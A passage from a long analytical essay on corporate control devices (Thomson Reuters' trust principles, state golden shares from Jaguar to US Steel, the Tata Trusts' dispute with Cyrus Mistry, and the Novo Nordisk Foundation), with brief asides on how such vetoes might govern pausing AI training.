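The recent disputes have been about Thomson Reuters' other products. The company sells CLEAR, an investigation database, to police forces and to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The B.C. General Employees' Union, a Canadian shareholder, has objected to these sales for years. In 2025 it asked the company to make sure the Trust Principles were "sufficient for proactively governing AI-related risks", according to Board Agenda's *Thomson Reuters pressed over AI governance ahead of AGM* (2025). The board recommended voting against the proposal and said the company already had rigorous principles for data and AI.

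An investor statement on a website run by PRI, an investor network, argued that the Principles were designed for news and were too weak to deal with human rights risks. It said Thomson Reuters had itself acknowledged this and had pointed instead to the UN's guidelines on business and human rights. If so, the union and the company agreed that the Principles were not suited to human rights risks, although the second Principle still covers the integrity of the whole company.

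In 2026 the union BCGEU proposed an independent assessment of how Thomson Reuters' law enforcement and immigration products affect human rights. Its memo to shareholders, *The Risk Multiplier* (2026), put the active contracts at up to $60 million. The proposal won only about 3% of the vote on 10 June, according to Arab News' *Shareholder challenge to Thomson Reuters over ICE contracts wins only slim support* (2026). The Thomson family holds about 77% of the votes cast in the director elections at that meeting, so if it voted against the proposal, roughly 13% of the other votes supported it.

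Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, then the trustees' chairman, told former staff that the trustees were not "some kind of a committee that receives complaints", according to The Baron's *Trust Principles 'alive and well and kicking'* (2014). But they do check whether Woodbridge's intended vote on each shareholder resolution is consistent with the Principles. If they had decided that the Principles called for the assessment, they could have required Woodbridge to vote for it, and the family's shares would have been enough to pass the proposal.

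## Government golden shares, from privatised companies to US Steel

In 1984, the year Reuters issued its Founders Share, the British government kept a very similar share in the carmaker Jaguar. Both shares protected a rule that no investor could hold more than 15% of either company. But a government minister held the Jaguar share, and ministers have more aims than trustees and more ways to pursue them.

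### Why Britain kept £1 shares

When Britain privatised companies, ministers wanted some say over who would own them. One minister told Parliament that the golden share in Jaguar protected it from unwelcome takeovers "in its formative years as an independent company" (Hansard, 1986). The share was due to lapse at the end of 1990, but the government gave it up a year early, and Ford bought Jaguar.

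Most of the early shares were temporary, like Jaguar's. By November 1998 the government had issued 51 and still held 20, according to Hansard (1998). The shares in British Aerospace and Rolls-Royce, which supplied the armed forces, and in BAA, which ran Heathrow and other airports, had no expiry date.

A minister described the usual terms of a golden share in Hansard (1996). The government could redeem its share at any time for its face value, usually £1. Nobody else could hold more than 15% of the company, and the directors could cancel the votes on any excess. Changing these clauses required the government's written consent. Some golden shares, mainly in companies with defence or security work, also covered the nationality of directors, the sale of important assets and total foreign ownership. None of the shares carried a vote at general meetings or let ministers interfere in daily business.

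These clauses gave the government a veto over takeovers without mentioning takeovers. A bidder that bought 40% of the shares could vote only 15%. It could ask the other shareholders to delete the limit, but even a unanimous vote would fail if the minister refused consent.

The golden shares in the twelve regional electricity companies of England and Wales began to expire in March 1995, and buyers acquired all but one of the companies within two years, according to ECGI's summary of Oxera's research. This is the best evidence that the limit worked. The companies' shareholders received large premiums that the limit had kept from them. The figures can't show whether the public gained anything from the delay.

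Ministers hardly ever refused consent in public. When an MP asked how often the government had used its special shares in the previous year, a minister knew of only three cases (Hansard, 2000). In all three, the company had asked for consent to a restructuring and got it. Ministers also declined to say what would make them refuse. One told MPs that it was "not possible to define in advance" when the government would use its rights (Hansard, 1995). That left ministers free to respond to unexpected events, but buyers could not find out beforehand which bids ministers would accept.

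### What the European court would accept

The European Union's treaties ban restrictions on the movement of capital between member states. The European Commission, which enforces the treaties, argued that golden shares broke this rule even when they treated domestic and foreign investors alike, because people are less willing to buy into a company if a government can block its main decisions. The European Court of Justice largely agreed. It gave 18 rulings on golden shares between 2000 and 2013, and only two of the arrangements survived, according to ECGI. The best-known rulings were these:

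| Ruling | What the state or its law could do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2002 (Elf-Aquitaine, oil) | Approve or refuse any holding above a tenth, a fifth or a third of the votes, and any sale of most of the assets of four subsidiaries | Unlawful |
| Belgium, 2002 (pipelines and gas) | Object to sales or changes of use of strategic assets, and annul decisions that conflicted with energy policy | Lawful |
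| Spain, 2003 (Repsol, Telefónica, Endesa and others) | Approve or refuse mergers, break-ups and major sales | Unlawful |
| United Kingdom, 2003 (BAA) | Refuse consent to winding up the company or selling an airport; a 15% limit on voting shares | Unlawful |
| Germany, 2007 (Volkswagen) | Cap any shareholder at 20% of the votes, let a 20% holder block major decisions, and reserve board seats for the state | Unlawful |
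| Portugal, 2010 (Portugal Telecom) | Veto strategic decisions | Unlawful |

Under EU law, a government can defend a golden share that restricts investment by showing that it serves an important public interest, treats all investors alike and goes no further than necessary. In *Commission v Belgium* (2002), the European Court of Justice upheld a veto that was narrow enough to meet this test.

Belgium held one share in each of two companies that carried and stored the country's fuel. If either company wanted to sell its pipelines, pledge them as security or change their use, it had to notify the energy minister, who had 21 days to object. The minister also appointed two non-voting government representatives to each board. If they thought a board decision conflicted with national energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. The request suspended the decision, which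 became final if the minister did not annul it within eight more working days.

Several features persuaded the Court. The companies did not need advance permission and could go ahead unless the minister objected. The power covered only strategic assets and particular decisions about them. The minister could act only when energy policy was under threat, and had to give formal reasons, which a company could challenge in court.

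The Commission reasonably objected that a veto does not itself supply gas. It argued that long-term supply contracts or a licensing system would secure supplies better and restrict investors less. The Court replied that such measures might not allow a quick enough reaction in a crisis, and that detailed rules for the whole industry could restrict companies more than an occasional government objection. Belgium had told the Commission in 1998 that it had never used the rights, so the Court was approving a dormant veto.

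Spain's scheme lacked nearly all the features that led the European Court of Justice to uphold Belgium's. The Court's *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules* (2003) explains that companies needed prior approval for decisions fundamental to their existence, that officials had very broad discretion, and that investors could not tell what would lead to a refusal. Companies could sue, but the law gave judges no precise criteria for reviewing a decision. The Court also held that the scheme's ten-year limit did not make it lawful. Belgium's golden shares had no expiry date, and the time limits that had helped its case were the minister's deadlines for each decision.

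In the BAA case, Britain argued that its share did not restrict investment because the rules were in the company's own articles and came under private company law. It did not argue that the share served a public interest. This was an odd position, since Britain had supported Belgium a year earlier and had partly conceded that the Belgian shares were restrictive. The Court rejected the argument and ruled against Britain without considering whether the BAA share was justified. Law Gazette's *Golden shares* pointed out that Britain could still try to justify its other shares, and it kept those in BAE Systems (formerly British Aerospace) and Rolls-Royce, which Hansard (2003) listed two months after the ruling. Britain redeemed the BAA share that October, but the 15% limit stayed in the company's articles until shareholders removed it in July 2004.

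Germany resisted for longer. Its special law for Volkswagen let any holder of 20% of the votes block major decisions, while ordinary German law requires more than 25%. This gave a veto to the state of Lower Saxony, which held about 20%. After the 2007 ruling, Germany dropped the voting cap and the reserved board seats but kept the 20% threshold. The Court rejected the Commission's second challenge in 2013.

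Werner, a political scientist whose research ECGI summarises, found that governments gave up golden shares more readily when they had another way to protect the same interest. France could still screen foreign investment in energy companies, and Britain had regulators for water and electricity. Germany and Italy had no such substitute and fought for years to keep their golden shares.

### Portugal Telecom, 2010

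Portugal owned 54.2% of Portugal Telecom in 1995 and later sold its ordinary shares but kept 500 golden shares, according to the European Court of Justice's *La detenzione di «golden shares» nella Portugal Telecom* (2010). The European Commission took Portugal to court over the golden shares in January 2008, and the case was still pending when the government used its veto.

Portugal Telecom and its Spanish rival Telefónica each owned half of Brasilcel, a holding company that controlled Vivo, Brazil's largest mobile operator. On 6 May 2010 Telefónica offered €5.7 billion for Portugal Telecom's half, according to its *Significant Event* (2010). It raised the offer in early June, and again to €7.15 billion just before Portugal Telecom's shareholders met to vote on it.

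The government first asked state-owned banks that held shares to vote against the offer, according to the journal article *An Iberian falling out*. On 30 June, however, 73.9% of the votes cast were in favour. Holders of 68.7% of the capital took part, so the yes votes represented about half of all the shares. The government then used its golden shares to veto the sale. José Sócrates, the prime minister, said the government was acting "in the national interest" (Hatton, 2010, *Portugal blocks Telefonica bid for Vivo*).

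It was unclear from the first day whether the veto was legal. The chairman of the shareholders' meeting accepted the veto. Telefónica called it illegal and said Portugal Telecom's board had done the same at the meeting, but City A.M.'s *Portugal vetoes PT Vivo sale* quotes a more cautious board statement, which said it would obtain legal opinions. Telefónica kept its offer open until 16 July.

On 8 July the Court ruled that the golden shares were unlawful because the influence they gave the state could discourage investors from other member states. But the Court didn't say whether the ruling applied to the veto eight days earlier, Connectivity Business News noted. The government said it respected the ruling and would look for ways to comply while protecting national interests. Some analysts took this to mean that it would try to extract concessions from Telefónica, according to City A.M.'s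 *PT’s golden shares ruled illegal by EU*.

The offer still lapsed after the ruling. Portugal Telecom let the 16 July deadline pass and asked for more time, which Telefónica refused (Reuters' *Telefonica gives up on PT's Vivo stake* (2010)). Telefónica threatened to dissolve the joint venture. On 28 July the companies agreed a price of €7.5 billion, of which Telefónica would pay €4.5 billion at closing and the rest by October 2011. The same day, Portugal Telecom announced that it would buy 22.38% of Oi, another Brazilian operator, according to Telecompaper's *PT to sell Vivo to Telefonica, buy stake in Oi*. The Portuguese government had already cleared the sale, according to an El País report cited by Fierce Network.

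The veto explains at most a small part of the increase in price. Telefónica had already raised its offer by €1.45 billion, or 25%, before the shareholders voted. After the veto it added €350 million, or 5%, and it might have paid some of that anyway to end a dispute with its partner. The government could also cite the Oi stake, which kept Portugal Telecom in Brazil.

The veto delayed the sale by four weeks and then brought the government into the negotiation over its terms, even though the Court had ruled the golden shares unlawful in the meantime. The government blocked the deal in a few hours, while the Commission's case had taken two and a half years. Portugal Telecom's shareholders abolished the special rights in 2011, after Portugal agreed to this as a condition of an international rescue loan.

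### The US Steel share

The US federal government obtained a golden share in US Steel, a company it had never owned. Nippon Steel, a Japanese steelmaker, had agreed to buy US Steel for nearly $15 billion. President Biden blocked the purchase just before he left office, but President Trump allowed it in June 2025 on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. *Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) summarises the terms, which include the golden share.

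The share carries the right to appoint one independent director, according to S&P Global, and a list of decisions that need the president's written consent. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, published a version of the list that month. Without consent, US Steel may not:

- reduce or delay the investment that Nippon Steel promised
- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal home out of the United States
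- change its name
- move production or jobs abroad
- close or idle a plant before a certain date, except for ordinary temporary stoppages

US Steel's charter gives the veto to Donald Trump or someone he designates while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time, according to Spotlight PA (2025). The national security agreement also requires a majority of US citizens on the board, and the company appointed three independent American directors in July (Nippon Steel, *U. S. Steel Announces Board of Directors*, 2025). The steelworkers' union said it was disappointed with the deal (Boak and Levy, *Trump administration offers details of its ‘golden share’ in US Steel deal*, 2025).

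The first dispute came within three months, over Granite City Works, a mill in Illinois. In September 2025 US Steel told about 800 workers there that it would stop processing steel slabs at the mill in November, though it would keep paying them. According to The Wall Street Journal, Lutnick called David Burritt, the chief executive, and said Trump would use the golden share to stop this. On 19 September the company reversed its decision and said it would keep supplying the mill with slabs.

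US Steel might have argued that a mill whose workers were still on the payroll had not closed, and a court might have had to decide what "idle" meant. The company backed down, so the clause went untested. Two months later Trump delegated these powers to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, writing that the government "must closely monitor" US Steel (Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*).

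US Steel's charter requires the president's written consent, so his silence stops the company, whereas in Belgium a company could go ahead if the minister didn't respond. The clause that Spotlight PA quotes also doesn't list what the president must consider before refusing. Under that clause alone, a president could refuse consent to save jobs in a state he hopes to win at the next election, and it would be hard to show that he had misused the power. A supporter of the deal could answer that Nippon Steel accepted these terms voluntarily, and that a company that has promised to keep its mills open can't complain when the government holds it to the promise.

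### Why a state's veto differs from a trust's

Most of a government's power in these disputes comes from sources other than its golden share. Portugal's government could call on state-owned banks. The administration that telephoned US Steel also sets the tariffs that protect the company from imported steel, so its chief executive has good reason to give way without legal action. A private trust with the same clause can rely only on the clause and the courts. This also helps to explain Werner's finding, since a government that gives up a golden share can still use a regulator, while trustees who give up theirs usually have no other means of control.

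A government also risks less than trustees do by refusing a sale, because its budget doesn't depend on the company's dividends and it doesn't need the company to pay its legal bills. Portugal Telecom's shareholders bore the risk that Telefónica would walk away, while the prime minister could expect some credit from voters for standing up to a Spanish buyer. Trustees who block a profitable sale face the same shareholder complaints without voter support.

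Governments use their vetoes for whatever matters to them at the time. The "national interest" Sócrates cited could have covered almost any reason, and the US Steel clause mixes national security with jobs and the company's name. A trust deed at least gives its trustees a stated purpose by which others can judge them. Elections also change who holds the veto. British ministers who believed in open markets consented to what companies asked for, and a later government with the same shares could have refused. A government veto therefore gives a company's founders little assurance about how ministers will use it in ten years' time.

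European law is the main check on this discretion, and it applies specifically to states. In a 2006 Dutch case, the Court held that a state acts as a public authority even when it holds its special share under ordinary company law, so it must justify the share as it would a regulation. The United States has no equivalent rule for the US Steel share. Private trustees are bound by the terms of their trust, but it may be that only one person, or nobody, has standing to enforce those terms.

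Australia has a narrower arrangement with the shipbuilder Austal, which in 2025 gave the government information rights and a veto over its defence shipbuilding subsidiary, and an option to buy the business if control of Austal changes, according to ECGI. Austal proposed the share itself, partly to defend against unwelcome buyers. The option lets the government act if its objection fails, which a veto alone would not.

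The Granite City dispute also shows that a veto can force a company to continue an activity. US Steel wanted to stop work at a mill, but stopping required the government's consent, so the government could keep the mill running. A government that thought its country was in a race to build advanced AI might ask for a similar clause in an AI developer's charter, requiring its consent to suspend training. It could then use its golden share to block a pause that the developer's directors wanted.

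## Tata Trusts and the removal of Cyrus Mistry

The holder of a golden share often owns nothing else in the company, but India's Tata Trusts, a group of charities, own about two thirds of Tata Sons and also have a veto right in its articles. In 2016 they removed its chairman, Cyrus Mistry, and in 2021 they won the lawsuit brought by his family's companies. Ratan Tata, who led the trusts during the dispute, died in 2024, and the trustees have since used the same powers against each other.

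### Who owns Tata Sons

Tata Sons is the holding company of the Tata group. It runs no business of its own but holds controlling stakes in the group's operating companies, which include Tata Steel, Tata Motors and the software firm Tata Consultancy Services. Tata Sons put the group's revenue for 2015–16 at $103.5 billion and its workforce at more than 660,000, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Tata Consultancy Services Limited v. Cyrus Investments Pvt. Ltd* (2021). The trusts held 65.89% of Tata Sons. The Shapoorji Pallonji Group, which belongs to Mistry's family, held 18.37%, and Tata operating companies held 12.87%.

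The two main charities are the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust and the Sir Ratan Tata Trust, which support education, health, livelihoods and the arts. According to ThePrint, the Maharashtra Public Trusts Act, which governs them, gives their chairman no distinct authority. Ratan Tata's influence over the other trustees was therefore mostly personal, and his successor did not inherit it with the job.

The trusts' stake also gives them an income, so they can pay their own lawyers. The Shapoorji Pallonji Group received about 8.7 billion rupees in dividends from Tata Sons between 1991 and 2016, so the trusts, with more than three times as many shares, probably received around 31 billion.

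### What the articles give the trusts

As long as the Tata Trusts hold at least 40% of Tata Sons' ordinary shares, Article 104B of the company's articles lets the two main trusts jointly choose a third of its directors, and dismiss and replace them. If the trustees disagree on a choice, the decision goes to a majority of the two trusts' combined trustees.

Article 121 adds the veto. Any matter that the board decides by majority also needs the votes of most of the trust-chosen directors present. News reports often describe this as a veto over certain major decisions, as Outlook Business' *Why Tata trustees are sparring over Tata Sons board appointment* does, but the wording covers everything the board votes on. The list of major decisions is in Article 121A, which forces management to bring them to the board:

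- the five-year strategy and the annual business plan
- borrowing that takes debt above twice the company's net worth
- investments of more than 1 billion rupees outside the annual plan
- any issue of new shares
- any sale or pledge of Tata Sons' stakes in the main group companies, unless the annual plan already covers it
- anything that affects the trusts' shareholding or their rights
- how Tata Sons votes at the shareholders' meetings of those companies

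Management cannot avoid the veto by deciding these matters without a board vote. Under Article 86, shareholders cannot hold a valid general meeting unless a representative of the two main trusts attends. Under Article 118, a committee of five proposes the chairman. The trusts name three of its members and choose its head, and the committee cannot meet without most of the members the trusts named, according to Business Standard.

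Shareholders adopted Articles 104B and 121 in September 2000, at a meeting that Mistry's father attended. They changed the committee rules in December 2012, just before Mistry became chairman. In April 2014 they amended Article 121 and added Article 121A. BloombergQuint's *Five Amendments That Made Cyrus Mistry A ‘Lame Duck Chairman’* (2016) argued that the amended Article 121 effectively shifted control to the trusts. Mistry, then chairman, was a party to the 2014 resolution.

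### October 2016

Ratan Tata had chaired Tata Sons for 21 years when Mistry succeeded him in December 2012. Tata became chairman emeritus and continued to head the trusts, whose nominees had picked Mistry.

The two sides disagreed about strategy. Mistry warned in emails that losses at unprofitable group companies could grow. His family's companies later blamed decisions from Ratan Tata's time, including those to buy the British steelmaker Corus and to make the Nano, a small car that lost money year after year. Tata Sons replied that Mistry was slow to fix known problems, that his business plans lacked detail, and that he had a conflict of interest over contracts for his family's firms.

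They also disagreed about how much the trusts should hear in advance. The Mistry side complained that Ratan Tata and Noshir Soonawala, a retired Tata executive who advised the company, demanded to clear items before they reached the board. In spring 2016, Mistry took advice from Nitin Nohria, a director the trusts had nominated, and drafted rules on the trustees' role, which he sent to Ratan Tata on 15 May. Tata's lawyers later pointed out that Mistry's draft accepted prior consultation with the trusts, so the argument seems to have been about the limits of that consultation.

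The clearest example came a month later, when Tata Power signed papers on 12 June to buy another company, Welspun. Tata Sons' board discussed the purchase on 29 June, and the trusts' directors left the room to take instructions from Ratan Tata. The Mistry family thought this showed that the directors were taking orders from someone who wasn't on the board. The company law tribunal instead faulted Mistry, holding that Article 121A required him to bring the purchase to Tata Sons' board before Tata Power signed. Both criticisms seem fair to me. The trusts had a veto over Tata Sons' decisions, but it had little effect once a subsidiary had committed itself. An AI developer could get round a carelessly drafted pause veto in the same way, by training a model through a subsidiary.

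The day before that board meeting, the committee that reviews executives had praised Mistry's performance, and the board unanimously approved the committee's review. On 8 August three new directors joined. On the morning of 24 October Ratan Tata, with Nohria present, asked Mistry to resign. The trusts then met separately and decided to remove him. When the board met at two o'clock, one of the trusts' directors proposed the removal, and within an hour Ratan Tata was interim chairman. Tata Sons said Mistry had lost the confidence of seven of its nine directors.

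The veto right did not remove Mistry, because it can only block decisions. The trusts' nominees filled a third of the board and needed other directors to vote with them. But those directors knew that the trusts owned two thirds of the shares and could vote them out at the next shareholders' meeting. (The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish drug maker, did replace most of a board in 2025.)

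Mistry was still a director of Tata Sons and of several operating companies. He wrote an angry letter to the board, which the press obtained. In December 2016 shareholders voted him off the boards of three companies, including Tata Consultancy Services, where 93% of the votes went against him. He resigned from the other operating companies' boards, and in February 2017 Tata Sons' shareholders removed him from its board. By then N. Chandrasekaran was taking over as chairman.

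### Three rulings on the same veto

In December 2016, two Mistry family companies filed a case with the National Company Law Tribunal under an Indian law that lets shareholders complain that the people in control are running a company in a way that oppresses or harms them. Complainants normally need to hold a tenth of the share capital. The tribunal put the two companies' holding at about 2%, so the parties spent most of 2017 arguing over whether the case could go ahead.

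The tribunal, an appellate tribunal and the Supreme Court then reached these conclusions:

| Question | Tribunal, July 2018 | Appellate tribunal, December 2019 | Supreme Court, March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the veto of the trusts' directors oppress the minority? | No. It gives the trusts less than their shareholding would | Yes, in practice. It makes the majority's decision subordinate to the trusts | No |
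| May the trusts settle their position before board meetings? | Yes. Ratan Tata gave advice and did not interfere | No. It makes the board's independence irrelevant | Yes. Any institutional shareholder does so |
| Was Mistry's removal lawful? | Yes. The board had lost confidence in him | No. He gets his job back | Reinstatement overturned |
| May Tata Sons force a shareholder to sell its shares, as Article 75 allows? | Yes | Only in exceptional circumstances | Yes. The company had never used the power, so nobody could complain of misuse |

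The Supreme Court of India upheld the veto for several reasons. The trusts owned 66% of the shares, so under the ordinary rules they could have filled the whole board, but Article 104B guaranteed them only a third of the seats. The Court called the veto a limited right. The articles were also a contract, and Mistry's family had accepted every amendment made since it bought its first shares in 1965.

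The Court sharply criticized the family for changing its position. The family first wanted to abolish the articles, then to delete only the veto, and finally to limit the veto to the matters in Article 121A and get a similar veto of its own. The judges doubted that the family was fighting on principle. They also noted that its stake had cost about 690 million rupees and was worth around 584 billion by March 2016, and asked whether oppression had produced that return.

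The hardest legal question was whether directors nominated by the trusts owe loyalty to the company alone, as the Mistry family argued. The Court held that a director nominated by a charity also owes a duty to the charity, and that the two duties rarely conflict because charities act in the public interest.

This part of the ruling drew the most criticism, including a critique by Varottil (2021) in *Supreme Court on Directors’ Duties in the Tata/Mistry Case*. Unni (2021), in *Supreme Court’s Mistry-Tata Judgment*, argued that a director must put the company's interests first and supported the family's request for a review. Moneylife's *Listing Tata Sons Key to Reforming Governance* objected that the Court had applied the logic of investors' rights to charitable trusts. Unni's objection about loyalty seems right to me, because a charity's trustees can disagree about what serves the charity,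 and then a director can't serve the public interest simply by doing what the trustees want.

The Court's argument from ownership is much stronger, but it helps only trustees who own a lot of shares. The holder of a single golden share could not have filled the board and would have to rely on the argument that the articles are a contract.

The trusts took four years and three months to win. The dispute led to 15 appeals to the Supreme Court, some of which three operating companies had to bring. For a time, Tata Sons also faced a ruling that Chandrasekaran's appointment, made almost three years earlier, was illegal. The Mistry family kept its 18% stake and now supports a stock market listing that the trusts' chairman opposes.

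### The trustees divide

Ratan Tata died on 9 October 2024. Two days later the trustees unanimously chose his half-brother Noel Tata to lead the trusts (Mookerji 2026, *Tatas' troubled trusts*). Noel Tata joined the Tata Sons board the next month but could not become its chairman, because a 2022 change to Article 118 bars anyone from leading both the trusts and the company.

The trustees still agreed about policy in July 2025, when they resolved to oppose a listing of Tata Sons and unanimously backed a third five-year term for Chandrasekaran. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had classed Tata Sons as a large financial company in 2022 and given it three years to list. Tata Sons paid off its debts and asked for an exemption.

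The trustees first split openly over a seat on Tata Sons' board. In September 2025 they considered whether Vijay Singh, a former defence secretary, should remain one of their three nominee directors. Noel Tata and the industrialist Venu Srinivasan supported him, while Mehli Mistry, Pramit Jhaveri, Darius Khambata and Jehangir H. C. Jehangir opposed him. Singh resigned, according to Outlook Business. His four opponents proposed Mehli Mistry for the seat, but other trustees resisted, and the trusts were left with two nominee directors.

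In October a majority that included Noel Tata, Singh and Srinivasan refused to renew Mehli Mistry's term as a trustee. Mehli had been close to Ratan Tata, and Cyrus Mistry's family had attacked Mehli's business deals with the group during the lawsuit. In November Noel Tata's son Neville, aged 32, joined the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust with unanimous support.

By the spring of 2026 the alliances had changed. Srinivasan and Singh, who had helped Noel Tata remove Mehli Mistry, came out in favour of listing Tata Sons. *Noel Tata's opposition to Tata Sons' listing creates rift within Group*, by Sanjai and Nayak, reports that Srinivasan and Singh thought a listing would bring transparency and rigour. The trusts had earlier objected that it would dilute their control. Khambata, who had voted against Noel Tata's side in 2025, now joined him in opposing the listing. Srinivasan and Singh had both voted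 to remove Cyrus Mistry in 2016.

### The government's part

On 8 October 2025 India's home and finance ministers met Noel Tata and Chandrasekaran to discuss the dispute. The government holds no golden share in Tata Sons, and the ministers had no formal role beyond the meeting. Regulators had more power. The central bank tightened its listing rules from July 2026 and refused Tata Sons' request for an exemption that September. Mookerji reports in *Tata Trusts meet 'routine', ahead of likely faceoff at Tata Sons board* that Maharashtra's Charity Commissioner, the state's charity regulator, froze the Sir Ratan Tata Trust's decision-making during 2026 over an alleged breach of new limits on permanent trustees.

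The trusts' ownership did not protect them from either regulator. A veto in a company's articles can stop the board, but it can't release the company from a legal duty to list. The freeze did more damage because Articles 86 and 104B both depend on the two main trusts acting together.

### One director against the other

On 12 August 2026 Chandrasekaran announced that he would not seek another term after February 2027, after learning that Noel Tata wanted a new chairman, according to The Daily Jagran's *Tata Trust Vs Tata Sons* (2026). The trusts accepted his decision and asked for a committee to find a successor. On 17 September, days after the central bank's refusal, Tata Sons' board gave him a new five-year term anyway and backed a listing. The board approved his term by four votes to one, with Srinivasan in the majority and Noel Tata against.

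According to DNA's *Tata Sons Crisis*, the trusts called the reappointment "legally void" because a majority of their nominee directors had not approved it. They seem to be right about the majority, since their two directors were on opposite sides. India Infoline's *At the AGM, Tata Sons approves amending the articles of association* (2022) reports an even stricter rule for appointing a chairman, under which all the trusts' directors must vote in favour. The board may argue that a renewal is not an appointment, but Article 121 seems to cover it either way.

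The case so far suggests that trustees with a large stake can win a dispute, but mainly when they agree among themselves and other directors support them. In 2016 the trusts' leaders were united and most of the board supported them. In 2026 the trusts held the same shares and had slightly stronger articles of association, but the board went ahead without them.

It is less true that the powers give no guidance when trustees disagree. The articles settle who picks the nominee directors, and that rule decided Singh's case in 2025. On a literal reading they also settle a tie between two nominees, since the proposal fails. (A pause veto could work the other way round. If it took a majority of trustees to order a halt, a tie would let the training run continue.)

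The articles leave open what happens when a nominee defies the trusts. In May and July 2025 the trusts resolved to keep Tata Sons private, and Srinivasan took part in both resolutions. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning he owed duties to both the trusts and the company, and could plausibly claim that the company had to obey its regulator. The trusts could have replaced him before the vote, but only if both main charities acted together, and the freeze may have prevented that. According to The New Indian Express' *Tata Sons boardroom feud spills into Tata Trusts* (2026), Srinivasan later complained to the Charity Commissioner that the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust had issued a resolution on 16 September, the day before the vote, to stop him taking part.

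On 28 September the trusts proposed merging two operating companies into Tata Sons, so that the central bank would no longer count it as a financial company. Srinivasan and Singh said nobody had consulted them. Mint's *Noel, three SDTT trustees slam Venu, Vijay over listing ‘epiphanies’* (2026) reports that in October Noel Tata and three other trustees of the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust accused the pair of "breach of fiduciary duties", mostly for campaigning in the press against the trusts' agreed position. Khambata, one of the four, had left the trust by mid-November, when he wrote another letter criticising the pair (Malik, *Khambata Accuses Tata Trusts V-Cs of 'Volte Face' on Tata Sons Listing*, 2026).

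On 25 November the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust and a smaller charity, the RD Tata Trust, voted three to two to sue Tata Sons and six of its directors over the reappointment. If one of the three changes sides, the trusts could drop the case, leaving no one to enforce the veto.

### Where the dispute stood in early December 2026

On 30 November the board approved a listing plan, which the central bank wanted by 11 December, and rejected the merger, according to DNA's *Tata Sons IPO approved despite Noel Tata's opposition* (2026). It also discussed buying out the Mistry family's stake for about 250 billion rupees. Business Standard's *Tata group stocks rally as Tata Sons board gives nod to listing* reports that 17 of the group's 26 listed stocks rose the next day.

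As shareholders, the trusts may still be able to stop the listing. Tata Sons is a private company and would have to change its articles before it could list. Indian law normally requires three quarters of the votes cast for such a change, and the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust alone owns 27.98%. But blocking the change would leave the company in breach of the central bank's rules, and the bank could penalise it.

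The board also asked for a shareholders' meeting to decide on Chandrasekaran's term. The trusts' 66% would settle the matter if they can cast those votes together. But Article 86 requires the presence of a representative whom the two main trusts have chosen jointly, and it is unclear whether the Sir Ratan Tata Trust can take part in that choice while the freeze lasts. If it cannot, the article, which protects the trusts from meetings held without them, could prevent the company from holding the meeting at all.

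## The Novo Nordisk Foundation's 2025 replacement of the board

In the autumn of 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish body that pays for medical research, used its votes to replace most of the board of the drugmaker Novo Nordisk because it wanted the company to move faster. The foundation owns little more than a quarter of the company, but it has enough votes to decide who fills every board seat that shareholders elect. India's Tata Trusts, by contrast, own two thirds of their company but still needed other directors' votes to dismiss its chairman.

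### A quarter of the shares and three quarters of the votes

The Foundation holds its stake through Novo Holdings, an investment company that it owns outright. Novo Nordisk has two classes of share. Novo Holdings has all the A shares, and investors trade the B shares in Copenhagen and, through depositary receipts, in New York. These were the holdings in February 2026, worked out from the share counts in Novo Nordisk's *Form 20-F 2025*, a filing with the American securities regulator:

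| Holding | Part of the share capital | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Holdings, A shares | 24.1% | 76.0% |
| Novo Holdings, B shares | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone else, B shares | 71.9% | 22.7% |

Each A share therefore carries ten times as many votes as a B share. Novo Holdings could sell all its B shares and still cast 76% of the votes, so a hostile bidder who bought all the remaining shares couldn't outvote it. It can't sell the A shares as long as the Foundation exists, and the Foundation's charter requires it to keep material influence over Novo Nordisk.

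Novo Nordisk's shareholders elect directors by simple majority for one-year terms. Employees elect four more for four-year terms, and the Foundation has no say over those. Before the dispute, the Foundation could therefore replace eight of the twelve directors.

### What the charter requires and who supervises it

The charter gives the Foundation three objects: to support medical research, hospital research on diabetes in Denmark, and other scientific, humanitarian and social causes. None concerns how cautiously or quickly Novo Nordisk should do business. The Foundation's board has added its own corporate mission, to be an "engaged owner" and to earn attractive returns.

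The Foundation has a large financial interest in those returns. It made grants of 10.9 billion kroner (about €1.5 billion) in 2025. Novo Nordisk's dividend for that year, 11.70 kroner a share, was worth about 14.7 billion kroner to Novo Holdings. The Foundation could survive a bad year at Novo Nordisk because Novo Holdings has other investments worth 238 billion kroner, which have supplied about half of its results over the past decade, according to the Foundation's annual report for 2025. But a bad year would still affect the Foundation. Novo Holdings (2026) attributed part of its lower income in 2025 to the lack of proceeds from a Novo Nordisk share buyback.

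The Foundation's board largely picks its own members. A nomination committee proposes candidates, and two thirds of the sitting members elected this way must approve them. Employees elect the rest. At least two members need a medical or scientific background. The board must be unanimous to dissolve the Foundation or change its objects. Other charter changes need approval from two thirds of the board and the consent of the Danish foundation authorities. Danish law on commercial foundations sets out how a board member can lose office. The Foundation also sends the Danish Business Authority a yearly list of its grant recipients and the amounts they received.

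The Guardian's trustees answer to no charity regulator, so the Danish system is stricter in that respect. The Danish rules protect the Foundation's charter and money, but they don't give officials a say in how it votes its shares.

### From May to November 2025

Demand for the obesity drug Wegovy had made Novo Nordisk Europe's most valuable company. Then its American rival Eli Lilly took market share, cheaper copies of Novo Nordisk's drugs appeared and several of its trials of new drugs had disappointing results. By May 2025 the share price had fallen 53% in a year, and the Foundation had told the board it was dissatisfied, according to Fortune (2025). The Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, had been the company's chief executive until the end of 2016.

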